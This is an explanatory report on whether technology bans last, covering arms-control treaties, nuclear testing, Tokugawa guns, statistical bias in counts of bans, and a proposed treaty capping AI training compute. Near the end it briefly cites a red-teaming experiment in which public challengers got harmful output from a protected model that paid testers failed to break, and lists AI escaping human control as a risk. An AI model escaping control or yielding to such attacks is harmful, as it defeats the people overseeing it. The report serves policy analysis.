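# Whether Technology Bans Last: What Survives a Prohibition and What Returns When It Is Lifted

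## What it means for a technology ban to last

A technology ban is a legal rule that forbids people to make, own, use or research a technology. Governments have banned weapons, pesticides, refrigerants and some kinds of medical research, and some people now want a ban on advanced AI. A ban can hold for decades and still leave in place everything needed to bring the technology back, although campaigners usually hope the technology will go away. A factory may stand idle with its machines in good order, its engineers may have taken jobs in a neighbouring trade, and its old customers may still want the product. Production can then resume soon after the ban ends, however long it lasted. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has even argued that prohibitions only ever postpone technologies.

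Asking whether a ban lasted means asking whether the law stayed in force, whether people obeyed it, and how much work it would take to undo its effects.

### What a ban forbids

Bans differ in which activities they forbid. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons but not their development. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a comparison of six arms control agreements, says that states did not ban developing, acquiring and stockpiling them until the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. For almost fifty years, a government could obey the ban and still keep an arsenal of biological weapons and the laboratories that developed them.

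In general, a ban on use affects factories and skills only indirectly, by shrinking the market. Even that effect is doubtful for weapons, because governments buy them as a deterrent. A ban on production stops factories from making the technology but leaves existing stock in place. A ban on possession applies to that stock, and a ban on research affects the people who would otherwise improve the technology or teach it to others. Many bans cover one or two of these activities and include exceptions. Keller and Appelman (2026), in *An anatomy of digital technology bans*, observe that bans on digital technologies "rarely amount to complete prohibitions". They treat such bans mainly as a way of talking about regulation, and sort this talk into geopolitical measures, protection of vulnerable groups, and bans in the public interest. If they are right, the word "ban" in a speech or headline is poor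 evidence of what the rule would forbid.

A moratorium is a ban announced as temporary, with or without an end date. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build no more fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles for five years. *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011), a study for the London charity VERTIC, describes this step as far from irreversible because both countries presumably kept their construction facilities ready to resume work. But calling a ban temporary does not reliably show how long it will last. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests under a moratorium in 1992. It signed a treaty against testing in 1996, and the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the country still had not resumed explosive tests almost three decades after the moratorium began.

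A phase-out is a process, not a rule like a ban or a moratorium. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, quotes the technology scholars Koretsky and van Lente, who define it as scaling down the production, use or research of a technology until society at large has abandoned it. A ban can lead to a phase-out, as can a better substitute or a slow, unplanned decline. The most important case here is a ban that does not lead to one.

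### Legal survival, compliance and restart time

This report uses three separate measures of whether a ban lasts. Legal survival is how long the rule stays in force. Compliance is how far people obey it during that time. Restart time is how long it takes for production or use to first resume after the ban ends.

Legal survival, compliance and restart time can diverge widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country called Norland bans the manufacture of an industrial solvent for thirty years, and nobody breaks the law. Norland's only solvent plant spends those years legally making a closely related chemical for hospitals, and it ships solvent again within four months of the ban's repeal. Neighbouring Sudland passes the same law, enforces it badly and repeals it after six years. By then the owner has sold the Sudland plant for scrap and the process engineers have retired, and nobody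 there makes a new batch for another nine years. Norland's ban did far better on legal survival and compliance, but far worse on restart time. Which ban was better depends on the worry behind it. Norland's thirty years without production matter a great deal if the solvent was poisoning rivers, but its ban gave very little protection against a sudden return.

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since March 1975, but not all its members have complied with it. It has no formal verification system. In 1992 the Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had continued an offensive programme while belonging to the treaty. Member states are also supposed to report on their biodefence laboratories and disease outbreaks; 35 did so in 2003, and 98 out of 185 in 2022, the best year so far. A missing report makes compliance hard to judge, though it does not prove that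 a state has a secret weapon. The number of years the treaty has been in force does not reflect the Soviet violation or the missing reports.

A ban can even stay in legal force longer because its terms are flexible. Nearly all arms control agreements let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Governments want this option because they cannot foresee their future security needs, and many would not sign without it. *The Irreversibility Paradox* reports the somewhat unexpected result that more flexible agreements proved more resilient. Its six cases, picked for their variety, cannot establish a general law, but they give reason to doubt that a treaty's age shows how tightly it binds its parties.

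Restart time is the hardest of the three to pin down, because nobody can observe it until the ban is over. Until then there are only plans and estimates, and the American test moratorium shows how slippery these are. From 1993 a presidential directive required the Department of Energy to be able to conduct an underground test within 24 to 36 months of a decision. In 2001 the Bush administration announced that it would cut this to 18 months by September 2005. In 2017 the department published a new reading of the directive, with three figures:

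- 6 to 10 months for a simple test with waivers
- 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented test of an existing warhead
- 60 months for a test to develop a new capability

An estimated restart time means little, then, unless it specifies what would restart. It also matters who makes the estimate. Ritchie cites a 2021 study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory which concluded that the United States would struggle to meet its own deadlines for resuming nuclear testing: the test teams had dispersed, first-hand knowledge had faded and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John C. Hopkins, a retired associate director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". Nobody had tried, so the official and sceptical estimates were both forecasts. The sceptics' view is more striking because the government was paying to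 maintain its ability to resume testing.

### What can outlast a ban

What decides restart time is what remains when the ban ends. Ritchie offers a way to list it. He starts from work by Shove, Pantzar and Watson, sociologists who describe a technology in use as a set of linked elements of three kinds, and he adds a fourth:

- Materials: objects, tools, hardware and infrastructure.
- Competencies: know-how and background understanding, including tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down.
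- Meanings: the beliefs, emotions and motives that make people want the technology or think it legitimate. Demand belongs here.
- Institutions, Ritchie's addition: formal organisations and shared patterns of practice.

A technology works because people keep these elements connected, which takes money and effort year after year. When the connections break, an element can disappear, lie dormant until someone reactivates it, or become part of another system, as when a weapons scientist moves to a civilian reactor programme. Dormant elements deserve the most attention after a ban because people have connected them before and know that it can be done. Ritchie borrows the terms "weak" and "strong" decline from Koretsky. In weak decline, production and use have stopped but the other elements remain, and reversal can be straightforward. In strong decline, the elements themselves have decayed, so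 anyone who wants the technology back must rebuild them as well as reconnect them.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whom Ritchie quotes, illustrates strong decline by describing a world without car factories, petrol or roads, where no living person has ever driven and everyone is content with some other form of transport. Libraries there might still hold photographs of cars and textbooks on motor mechanics, but in a sense the car would have been uninvented. A law against driving would not by itself bring a society close to that state.

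Ritchie's main evidence is the American nuclear weapons complex in the 1990s, where all four elements weakened together. The Soviet rival that had given the arsenal its meaning was gone. The Pentagon folded its nuclear agency into a new body, where nuclear weapons were one of four missions. Congress was worried enough about the loss of expertise to set up a commission on it. On the material side, the closure of the Rocky Flats plant left little choice but to stop producing the W-88 warhead, and officials estimated that moving the lost capabilities elsewhere would take at least 12 years. The uranium works at Oak Ridge shut down in 1994 over breaches of safety controls and did not restart until late in the decade. The government then invested heavily to stop the decline.

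No law barred the United States from having nuclear weapons during this period. The decline came from the loss of an enemy, environmental rules, tight budgets and neglect. Since a technology can decline without a ban, when one declines during a ban of any kind, the ban may be only part of the cause.

Ritchie calls his analysis speculative, since no established nuclear-armed state has yet disarmed, and he notes that scholars have hardly studied the deliberate dismantling of large technical systems. Some of the alarm he cites came from politicians who wanted the complex restored and had reason to exaggerate its problems. The case shows convincingly that the elements decay unless someone pays for their upkeep, but it cannot show that they would have decayed past recovery, because the government stepped in.

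### Degrees of irreversibility

Cliff and colleagues propose treating the irreversibility of disarmament as a matter of degree, based on how costly and difficult it would be to go back. They argue that the ordinary, all-or-nothing sense of the word is useless for disarmament because a government with enough will and money can always build weapons again. They then set out a scale of five levels for a state that gives up its nuclear weapons. The scale uses three technical terms. A pit is the core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium inside a warhead. Enrichment plants make uranium usable in bombs, and reprocessing plants separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel.

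| Level | What the state gives up | What it still has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assembled warheads; new production of material for weapons | Intact pits, stocks of material, all the plants |
| 2 | The pits as well | Stocks of uranium and plutonium, all the plants |
| 3 | All stocks usable in weapons; inspectors monitor every nuclear site | Enrichment and reprocessing plants in civilian use |
| 4 | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Reactors and other civilian facilities |
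| 5 | Every nuclear facility, reactors included | Trained people, documents, general industry |

Cliff and colleagues prefer to call a state at the bottom of the scale "unarmed" rather than "disarmed". Level 1 allows a state to mothball a plant, keeping it idle but maintained so that it can run again. Taking warheads off their missiles and storing them intact ranks below level 1, and a military could undo it in hours or days. At level 5, they estimate that a small developing country might need a decade or more to rearm. In practice, states have mostly stayed near the bottom of the scale. When Cliff and colleagues wrote, no treaty had required Washington or Moscow to dismantle any warheads, and the "disablement" work at North Korea's Yongbyon site aimed to delay a restart by only about a year.

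The study acknowledges that its levels are a simplification. The effect of giving something up depends on which ingredients a particular state would lack. Scrapping the factory that shapes pits is a serious setback for a country with no pits but makes almost no difference to one with a warehouse full of them. The scale is built around uranium and plutonium because getting hold of these is the hardest part of making a bomb; a technology with no such scarce ingredient would need a different scale. The levels also describe only materials and leave out competencies, meanings and institutions. The study does discuss the "endurance" of knowledge, and predicts that practical skills will fade over the generations, but no level depends on knowledge, so Ritchie's list is a useful supplement. For example, a level 4 country with a working corps of weapons designers is closer to a bomb than a level 4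 country whose last designer died twenty years ago.

Diplomats have used the word "irreversibility" for years without agreeing on a definition. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention it, and the principle entered the treaty's consensus documents only in 2000, according to a working paper submitted to the NPT Review Conference. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, report that most of the field accepts the idea that irreversibility is a spectrum, and that some experts think searching for a definition diverts effort from disarmament itself.

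There is little dispute that nuclear disarmament can always be reversed in purely technical terms. Mayhew and colleagues conclude this, as does a background paper for a conference at Wilton Park (2023), a British forum for diplomats, because the expertise will last for many generations and civilian nuclear power will preserve much of the infrastructure. Even Ritchie, who sets out to show that disarmament can last, concedes that a state determined to rebuild, whatever the time, difficulty and cost, will probably succeed.

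He therefore relies on a distinction from a 2018 paper by the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of governments and experts. "Total" irreversibility would be a permanent guarantee, which nobody can have. "Adequate" irreversibility is a degree high enough for the purpose, but it is hard to say how high that is. According to *The Irreversibility Paradox*, the partnership considers irreversibility adequate when a country cannot go back on its commitment without others finding out. This test seems to measure the wrong thing, because a state that could rearm in a week, in full view of inspectors, would pass it and still rank at the bottom of the five-level scale. Cliff and colleagues had warned against this confusion, pointing out that inspectors can detect rearmament and may deter it, but cannot prevent it.

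Detecting a violation helps if other governments have time to act. Cliff and colleagues imagine a country that secretly built ten bombs and then had to give them up. It has destroyed its enriched uranium but kept its enrichment plant, which is under inspection. To rearm, it would have to enrich enough new uranium before other governments responded effectively, which Cliff and colleagues think is improbable. It would not need to enrich any uranium if it still had a few finished bomb cores in storage.

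## How long past bans have lasted, and what the counts can show

The claim that prohibitions only postpone technologies rests on a count of past bans. Kevin Kelly published it in *The Futility of Prohibition* (2006), a post on his blog, The Technium. He looked for every large-scale prohibition of the last 1,000 years, meaning an official injunction against a specific technology by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture, and found about 40. His argument has four steps:

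1. Societies rarely ban technologies, and they struggle to enforce the bans they do pass.
2. A ban lasts little longer than a technology normally takes to go out of date. The few that held for centuries date from times when technology itself took centuries to change. Kelly's examples are guns in Japan (one century), exploration ships in Ming China (three) and silk reeling in Italy (two).
3. Technologies now go out of date faster, so bans have become shorter. Kelly supports this with a chart that plots the length of each ban against the year it began.
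4. A technology that one country bans will thrive in another and eventually come back.

Kelly concludes that "Prohibitions are in effect postponements." He leaves open whether bans work while they are in force, so his count measures how long bans remained law, not whether people obeyed them. He also grants that a delay can be useful, as the Amish find, or can give a better substitute time to appear.

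Forty bans in 1,000 years may simply mean that governments seldom tried to ban technologies, and the count does not show how long each ban lasted. The link between bans and obsolescence fits poorly with the conclusion, because a technology that is banned until it becomes obsolete may never come back. Kelly's answer is that a ban can hold off a particular version of a technology but cannot stop the technology itself. Whether a ban succeeded then depends on how broadly one defines the technology. A law that kept sailing ships out of a country until steamships replaced them would be a complete success against sail but only a delay for ocean travel. Kelly gives no figures for technologies coming back from abroad, and the point applies best to bans that a few countries adopt alone.

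That leaves the claim that bans have been getting shorter. It has data behind it, but the data have a serious flaw.

### Why finished bans look short

Kelly drew his chart in early 2006 and included only bans that had already ended. A ban begun in 1990 could therefore appear only if it had lasted 16 years or less, while one begun in 1500 could have lasted five centuries and still appeared. For each year later that a ban began, the longest duration the chart can show is one year shorter, regardless of how long bans actually last.

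Kelly's chart includes only bans that had ended, so it omits some very important ones that were still in force. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for almost 31 years when Kelly drew the chart. The protocol against blinding laser weapons, which Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, lists among the more successful bans, had been in force since 1998. The bans on leaded petrol and CFCs were also in force.

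Some arithmetic shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that nothing about bans has changed in centuries, and that every ban, old or new, has a 2% chance of ending in any given year. The average ban then lasts 50 years. A chart of finished bans drawn in 2006 would still look like this:

| Year the ban began | Longest possible duration | Share ended by 2006 | Average duration of the ended bans |
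|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 206 years | 98% | 47 years |
| 1900 | 106 years | 88% | 36 years |
| 1950 | 56 years | 68% | 23 years |
| 1990 | 16 years | 28% | 8 years |

Bans seem to have shrunk by more than four-fifths, in a world where by assumption they have not shrunk at all.

Statisticians call this problem right truncation, and it came up early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, a review of statistical methods, gives the example of a sample of people who fell ill and died by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March is in the sample only if they died in less than 16 days, and someone who fell ill on 31 March only if they died in less than five. The later patients appear to die faster even if the course of the disease has not changed. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* adds that the bias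 is worse while an outbreak is growing, because more of the cases are recent. The bias would also be worse for bans if governments have been passing more of them lately.

The chart probably over-represents long bans among the older ones, because historians are more likely to record a ban that lasted two centuries than one repealed after three years. It also over-represents short bans among the recent ones, and both errors make bans appear to have become shorter. Kelly may still be right that they have, but his chart would probably slope downwards even if they had not.

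A survival analysis would keep the bans that are still in force. Medical researchers use the method when some of their patients are still alive at the end of a study. The analyst records each ban's start date and either its end date or the fact that it was still in force at the last check. For each age at which a ban ended, the analyst then works out what fraction of the bans still under observation at that age continued past it. Multiplying these fractions up to a given age gives the estimated share of bans that last beyond it. A ban that is 31 years old and still in force is included for its first 31 years and then drops out, so the analyst doesn't have to guess when it will end.

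In an invented set of ten bans, four ended, after 5, 10, 20 and 30 years, and six are still in force, at ages 8, 15, 25, 40, 50 and 60. The finished bans lasted about 16 years on average, and a chart like Kelly's would show nothing longer than 30. In the survival analysis, nine of the ten bans under observation at age 5 continued past that age, as did seven of eight at age 10, five of six at age 20, and three of four at age 30. Multiplying these four fractions gives 0.49, so by this estimate about half of such bans outlast 30 years.

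To test Kelly's claim, an analyst would run the calculation separately for old and recent bans and compare them at the same age, checking, for example, whether a ten-year-old ban from the 1980s was more likely to end in the following year than a ten-year-old ban from the 1780s. The comparison would also need a list of bans compiled without regard to how they turned out, and getting that list is much harder than doing the calculation.

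### How a small yearly risk adds up

Even without a good list of past bans, simple arithmetic helps show what a claim that a ban lasts implies. If a ban has the same chance *p* of ending each year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of ending | Survive 10 years | Survive 50 years | Survive 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
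| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

A ban with a 2% risk of repeal each year has only a 36% chance of lasting fifty years, though it would seem very secure from one year to the next. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk has to be about 0.2%, or one in 475. It takes a long record to tell these two risks apart, because a ban would usually go ten years without repeal in either case.

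The risk that a ban will end is unlikely to be constant. It may jump after an election, or when a war gives a government reason to use a treaty's exit clause, and it may fall once the industry that opposed the ban has moved on to other products. Bans also differ in strength, and the weak ones tend to end first, so those that remain after fifty years are mostly strong ones and end less often. This alone makes an old ban more likely to last than a new one, even if no individual ban becomes more secure with age. The constant rate is best used to check intuitions, since nobody can work out the true rate from Kelly's list.

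### Collections of restraint

Kelly started from bans and asked when they ended, whereas Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, started from technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. He counts about 160 candidate cases and says that many of them need much more investigation. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, describes some of them. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, known as "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built.

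Maas thinks that people underestimate how common such decisions are. People tend to remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop, while a weapon that nobody built gets little mention, if anyone recorded it at all. This is a selection effect too, and it is a reason to doubt Kelly's pessimism.

But few of Maas's cases are bans. A treaty ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, but budget cuts, bureaucratic infighting and changes in taste account for many of the others. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The list is good evidence that technologies can stay unused for a long time, but much weaker evidence of how long laws against them last.

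AI Impacts, a research group that studies how societies respond to powerful new technologies, has taken fewer cases and examined them in more depth. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws together three studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger:

- Geoengineering to limit global warming, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has blocked even small experiments.
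- Nuclear power met an outright ban in Italy and costly regulation elsewhere. In the United States, safety oversight raised the cost of building a plant by a factor of ten. Holding back has sometimes cost countries tens of billions of dollars a year and thousands of lives.
- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethics boards rarely allow them. A board takes the blame for a trial that goes wrong and gets little credit for one that goes well.

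The companion list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, lists all three cases as ongoing, so none of them could appear on a chart of finished bans. But only Italy's law is a plain ban, because geoengineering is not explicitly illegal and researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. Start dates are also a matter of choice. AI Impacts gives three for nuclear power: the cancellation of a Californian plant in 1964, an Italian referendum in 1987 and Germany's decision in 2011 to close its reactors.

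Sceptics can reply that many of these technologies were unprofitable or premature, so forgoing them took little restraint. Maas includes the electric car, which lost its share of the American market early in the twentieth century. He attributes this to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, but weak batteries seem a likelier explanation. Sandberg attributes the success of the bans on human reproductive cloning to very low demand, and describes the weather modification of the Vietnam era as limited and unreliable. If hardly anyone wants a technology, or it barely works, its long absence is little evidence of how strong the rule against it is.

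AI Impacts concedes much of this. It mainly doubts whether anyone could have collected the enormous sums involved in its cases. The benefits of replacing coal with nuclear power go largely to the public as better health, and a drug company would not necessarily have earned more by selling its COVID-19 vaccine two months earlier. The amount someone could actually have collected might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

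Maas answers in part that people tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when the decision-makers had other reasons for stopping, including, in a few cases, real concern about the risks. Checking whether this is true of a given case requires archival research. Of the three cases that AI Impacts studied, geoengineering research seems to me the hardest to dismiss as unworkable.

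The modest damage from warming so far can explain why no country has deployed it, but not why scientists have avoided small, cheap experiments.

In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay on whether a long halt to AI research would need a police state, Heninger writes that most of the historical evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years. He considers this useful for thinking about a pause of 100 years, but much less so for one of 1,000. Many of his examples are still in force, so their full duration is not yet known. His caution about the longer period is well founded. If each ban has a 1% chance of ending each year, about 37% last a century, but only about one in 23,000 lasts a millennium. He thinks an institution survives that long only if each generation persuades the next that it is worth keeping.

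### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Kelly and Maas both count guns as a banned technology in Tokugawa Japan, which a dynasty of military rulers called shoguns governed from 1603 until the 1860s. Kelly says the ban lasted a century, and Maas says it lasted 250 years. Many historians of Japan would say there was no ban.

The story became famous through *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), a book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a review of the book, summarizes Perrin's account. Portuguese sailors brought firearms to Japan in 1543, during a civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making excellent copies. By 1575 one army could field 10,000 gunners. The samurai, who had spent their lives mastering the sword, resented peasants who could kill them after a little training. From the early seventeenth century the government therefore made gun manufacture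 a state monopoly and allowed very little production, and the use of guns died away until American warships arrived in 1853.

Perrin took this as proof that societies can control technology, while Kelly draws the opposite lesson from the same case. Watt doubted that a feudal country, closed to the outside world and long at peace, could prove Perrin's claim. According to Kirkus Reviews (1979), Perrin describes guns as having been abolished "without ever being officially proscribed", so even in his account there was no general legal ban.

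Japanese historians have disputed the account since the 1980s, and Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) summarises their case. The nearest thing to a ban came before the Tokugawa, in 1588, when the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to hand over their swords, bows, spears and firearms. But his officials cared mainly about who carried swords, which marked a man's rank, and they let villagers keep guns to shoot boar and deer. Under the Tokugawa, villagers often had more guns than the warriors. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned over 1,000 guns and the warrior class owned 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and 586 by 1836. After a large peasant uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back in 1639.

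The authorities did control what people used guns for. Enomoto describes an ordinance of 1610 that threatened to wipe out any village whose people used firearms, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water. Villages registered their guns, decided who was trustworthy enough to hold one, and sealed those that nobody was using. Peasants who brought guns to a protest fired them as signals, and lords mostly refrained from shooting at protesters. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) argues that people thought of guns as farm tools for much of the period, and that guns became weapons again only from the 1840s, when villagers grew afraid of roaming bands of outlaws.

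Gunsmiths kept working too. Galindo García (2026) reports in *Tools and regalia* that the shogunate made the town of Nagahama its authorised centre of production in 1607, and later paid the smiths there a stipend whether or not they made guns, to keep them from selling to anyone else. Smiths in the city of Sakai made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and about 2,500 a year in the 1660s, decades after the country had supposedly given up guns. Output in Sakai then collapsed. Galindo García gives two figures for the years around 1700, about 500 and fewer than 50, and the gap suggests that the numbers may be unreliable. Part of the trade had gone to rural smiths, and some owners bought guns secretly.

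The main loss was technical progress in firearms. The Japanese knew of the flintlock by 1643 but never adopted it. According to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from the Japanese ministry of land and transport (MLIT), smiths kept refining the matchlock musket, which remained the only kind of handheld firearm in the country until 1854.

Perrin still has defenders. One complains, in an essay in the online library of the Nippon Foundation, that specialists dismissed him over a few minor factual errors. But Perrin's theory was that guns all but vanished, so the hundreds of guns in a single mountain district are more than a minor error. The essay's stronger point is how strange it was for the world's biggest user of firearms to stop fighting with them, although two centuries of peace explain much of that.

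How this case should be entered in a table of bans depends on what the rule forbade. It should not be counted as a ban on owning guns. As a restriction on making them, it lasted about 250 years, though production never stopped. As a rule against using guns against neighbours, it began in 1610 and people largely obeyed it for two centuries.

The Ming ships have a similar problem. Sandberg dates the Chinese bans on overseas trade to 1371–1727, but calls their content, length and effect highly debatable because officials changed the policy's aims and severity over time. Heninger considers the narrower decision to stop sending out the great treasure fleets, and estimates that it delayed colonialism worldwide by about 50 years. Kelly names only three bans that lasted a century or more. Without the Japanese guns and the Chinese ships, he would have only Italian silk reeling, and very little evidence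 that bans used to last longer than they do now.

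## How bans are repealed, abandoned and brought back

How long a ban lasts depends partly on whether anyone has to act to end it. Some bans lapse unless a legislature votes to keep them, while others stay in force until a parliament, minister, court or treaty member ends them.

### Five ways out

In September 1994 the US Congress passed a ten-year ban on assault weapons, which prohibited the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic rifles and of new magazines holding more than ten rounds. People could keep the ones they already owned. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52–47 to extend the ban for another ten years, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The Senate then rejected the whole bill, the House never voted on an extension, and the ban lapsed that September. If the ban had had no expiry date, ending it would have required a repeal, which a majority in the Senate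 alone could have blocked.

A ban's opponents need a majority to repeal it, and sometimes much more. A constitutional amendment had imposed Prohibition, the American ban on making and selling alcoholic drinks, so ending it in 1933 took another amendment.

Bans can end most quickly when they are only government policy, as many are, because a minister or president can drop them without a vote. Friends of the Earth, an environmental campaign group, complains in its petition *Tell the Prime Minister to make the fracking ban permanent* that England's pause on fracking is not written into law, so any future government could easily lift it.

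Courts can also end a ban. In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos. A federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not shown that milder rules would fail. In 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported.

When a country withdraws from a treaty, the others usually remain bound by it. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that five European countries have recently left, or are leaving, the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. A government can evidently abandon a ban even when it has no legal way to end it. The landmine treaty does not let a country leave during a war, so in 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members answered that the treaty does not allow suspension either.

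### How treaties provide for their own end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, asks when governments should relax a treaty that limits AI development, and looks for precedents in weapons and environmental treaties. The table gives these treaties' main exit terms. "Extraordinary events" stands for the supreme-interests clause found in nearly all arms control agreements.

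| Treaty | Planned duration | Terms for leaving | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years at least | Two years' notice, no reason needed; the treaty then ends for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, since extended without limit | Extraordinary events, three months' notice | North Korea in 2003, though many members do not accept that it has left |
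| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Extraordinary events, six months' notice | United States in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Extraordinary events, three months' notice | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987), on the ozone layer | No end date | One year's notice, after the first four years | Nobody |
| START, on nuclear arsenals (1991) | 15 years, renewable | Extraordinary events, six months' notice | Nobody; it and its successor New START have both expired |
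| Paris Agreement, on climate (2015) | No end date | One year's notice, after the first three years | United States, which rejoined and then gave notice again |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | Extraordinary events, 12 months' notice, not during a war | Nobody |

None of these treaties sets out conditions for ending once it has met its goal. Their exit clauses mainly cover a state that wants to leave before then. A treaty against biological weapons doesn't need such conditions, because it would still be worth keeping in a world without those weapons. Most proposals to limit AI would need them, because their supporters want development to resume once it is safe enough. Anyone drafting such a treaty would have to write those conditions without a model from these earlier treaties.

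Leaving out an exit clause would not make the treaty permanent. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the members can always end a treaty if they all agree. Without an exit clause, a single member can leave only if the members meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A member can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but the test is strict. The members must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. Finke suggests that a member of an AI treaty might meet this test if a country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

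### Conditions for relaxing an AI agreement

Finke assumes an agreement among the NATO countries and China that caps training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. AI would still improve under the cap through better data and algorithms. A few weaker countries stay outside the agreement, and no member can switch off another's computers, so enforcement depends mostly on members' fear of a bad reputation. Governments would relax the agreement by raising the cap in steps, and a high enough cap would effectively end it.

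He grades seven possible arrangements against four standards. Accuracy means the condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, even when companies or campaigners try to game it. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the members have met the condition. Sovereignty means governments keep a plausible way out, and precedent means earlier treaties have successfully used something similar.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
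|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing | Medium | High | Low | Low or medium (Finke gives both) |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
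| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He graded them by his own judgement rather than calculating the grades from data, so his reasons are more useful than the grades.

A time limit is easy to check, but developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last years preparing to expand, and lobbyists could organise around the end date. Both problems could shorten restart time, because an industry that knows the date can have everything in place by then.

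A record free of AI-related incidents would show only that the AI systems already in use were fairly safe, while the agreement is meant to prevent much more powerful systems. Someone who opposed relaxing the agreement could also stage incidents. A global project, in which members developed AI together under restrictions they could tighten, might remove the race between companies. But it would need a level of cooperation that may be unprecedented, and if the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the cap in place by refusing.

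Preparedness, the only arrangement with a high grade for accuracy, covers research on making AI safe as well as society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. The difficulty is deciding when there is enough of it. Members could appoint a council of experts, but they might disagree with the council about which risks count. Finke therefore sketches narrower tests:

- Developers produce mathematical proofs that an AI system meets its safety requirements. He notes that many people in AI development treat this as unworkable.
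- Researchers explain a capable model's outputs through a complete list of the concepts that it computes with.
- Paid testers try for a fixed time to make a capable model produce harmful output, and all fail.
- Each government submits a plan for dealing with advanced AI.

The test with paid attackers shows how hard it is to choose a pass mark. In one experiment that Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none got harmful output on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a public challenge, several people did so within five days. Finke does not recommend relying on any one of these tests alone.

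His own plan puts the decision off. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The plan is modelled on the ozone treaties, which began in 1985 with a commitment to research and added binding limits two years later, but Finke would set the limits first and leave only the conditions for later. Like the assault weapons ban, his plan has the weakness that it needs a new decision to continue, so a member that wants the agreement to end may only have to refuse every proposal.

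A member could also leave on its own after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. To set this period, Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has been well behind, but acquires enough chips for a training run as large as the cap allows and begins building a data centre for them. Members would need to be free of the cap before that country could catch up. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, and the fastest completed construction of a leading data centre took about four, so he chooses four. In a study by Koremenos and Nau of 86 international agreements, four months falls at the 28th percentile, meaning that roughly seven in ten require at least that much notice.

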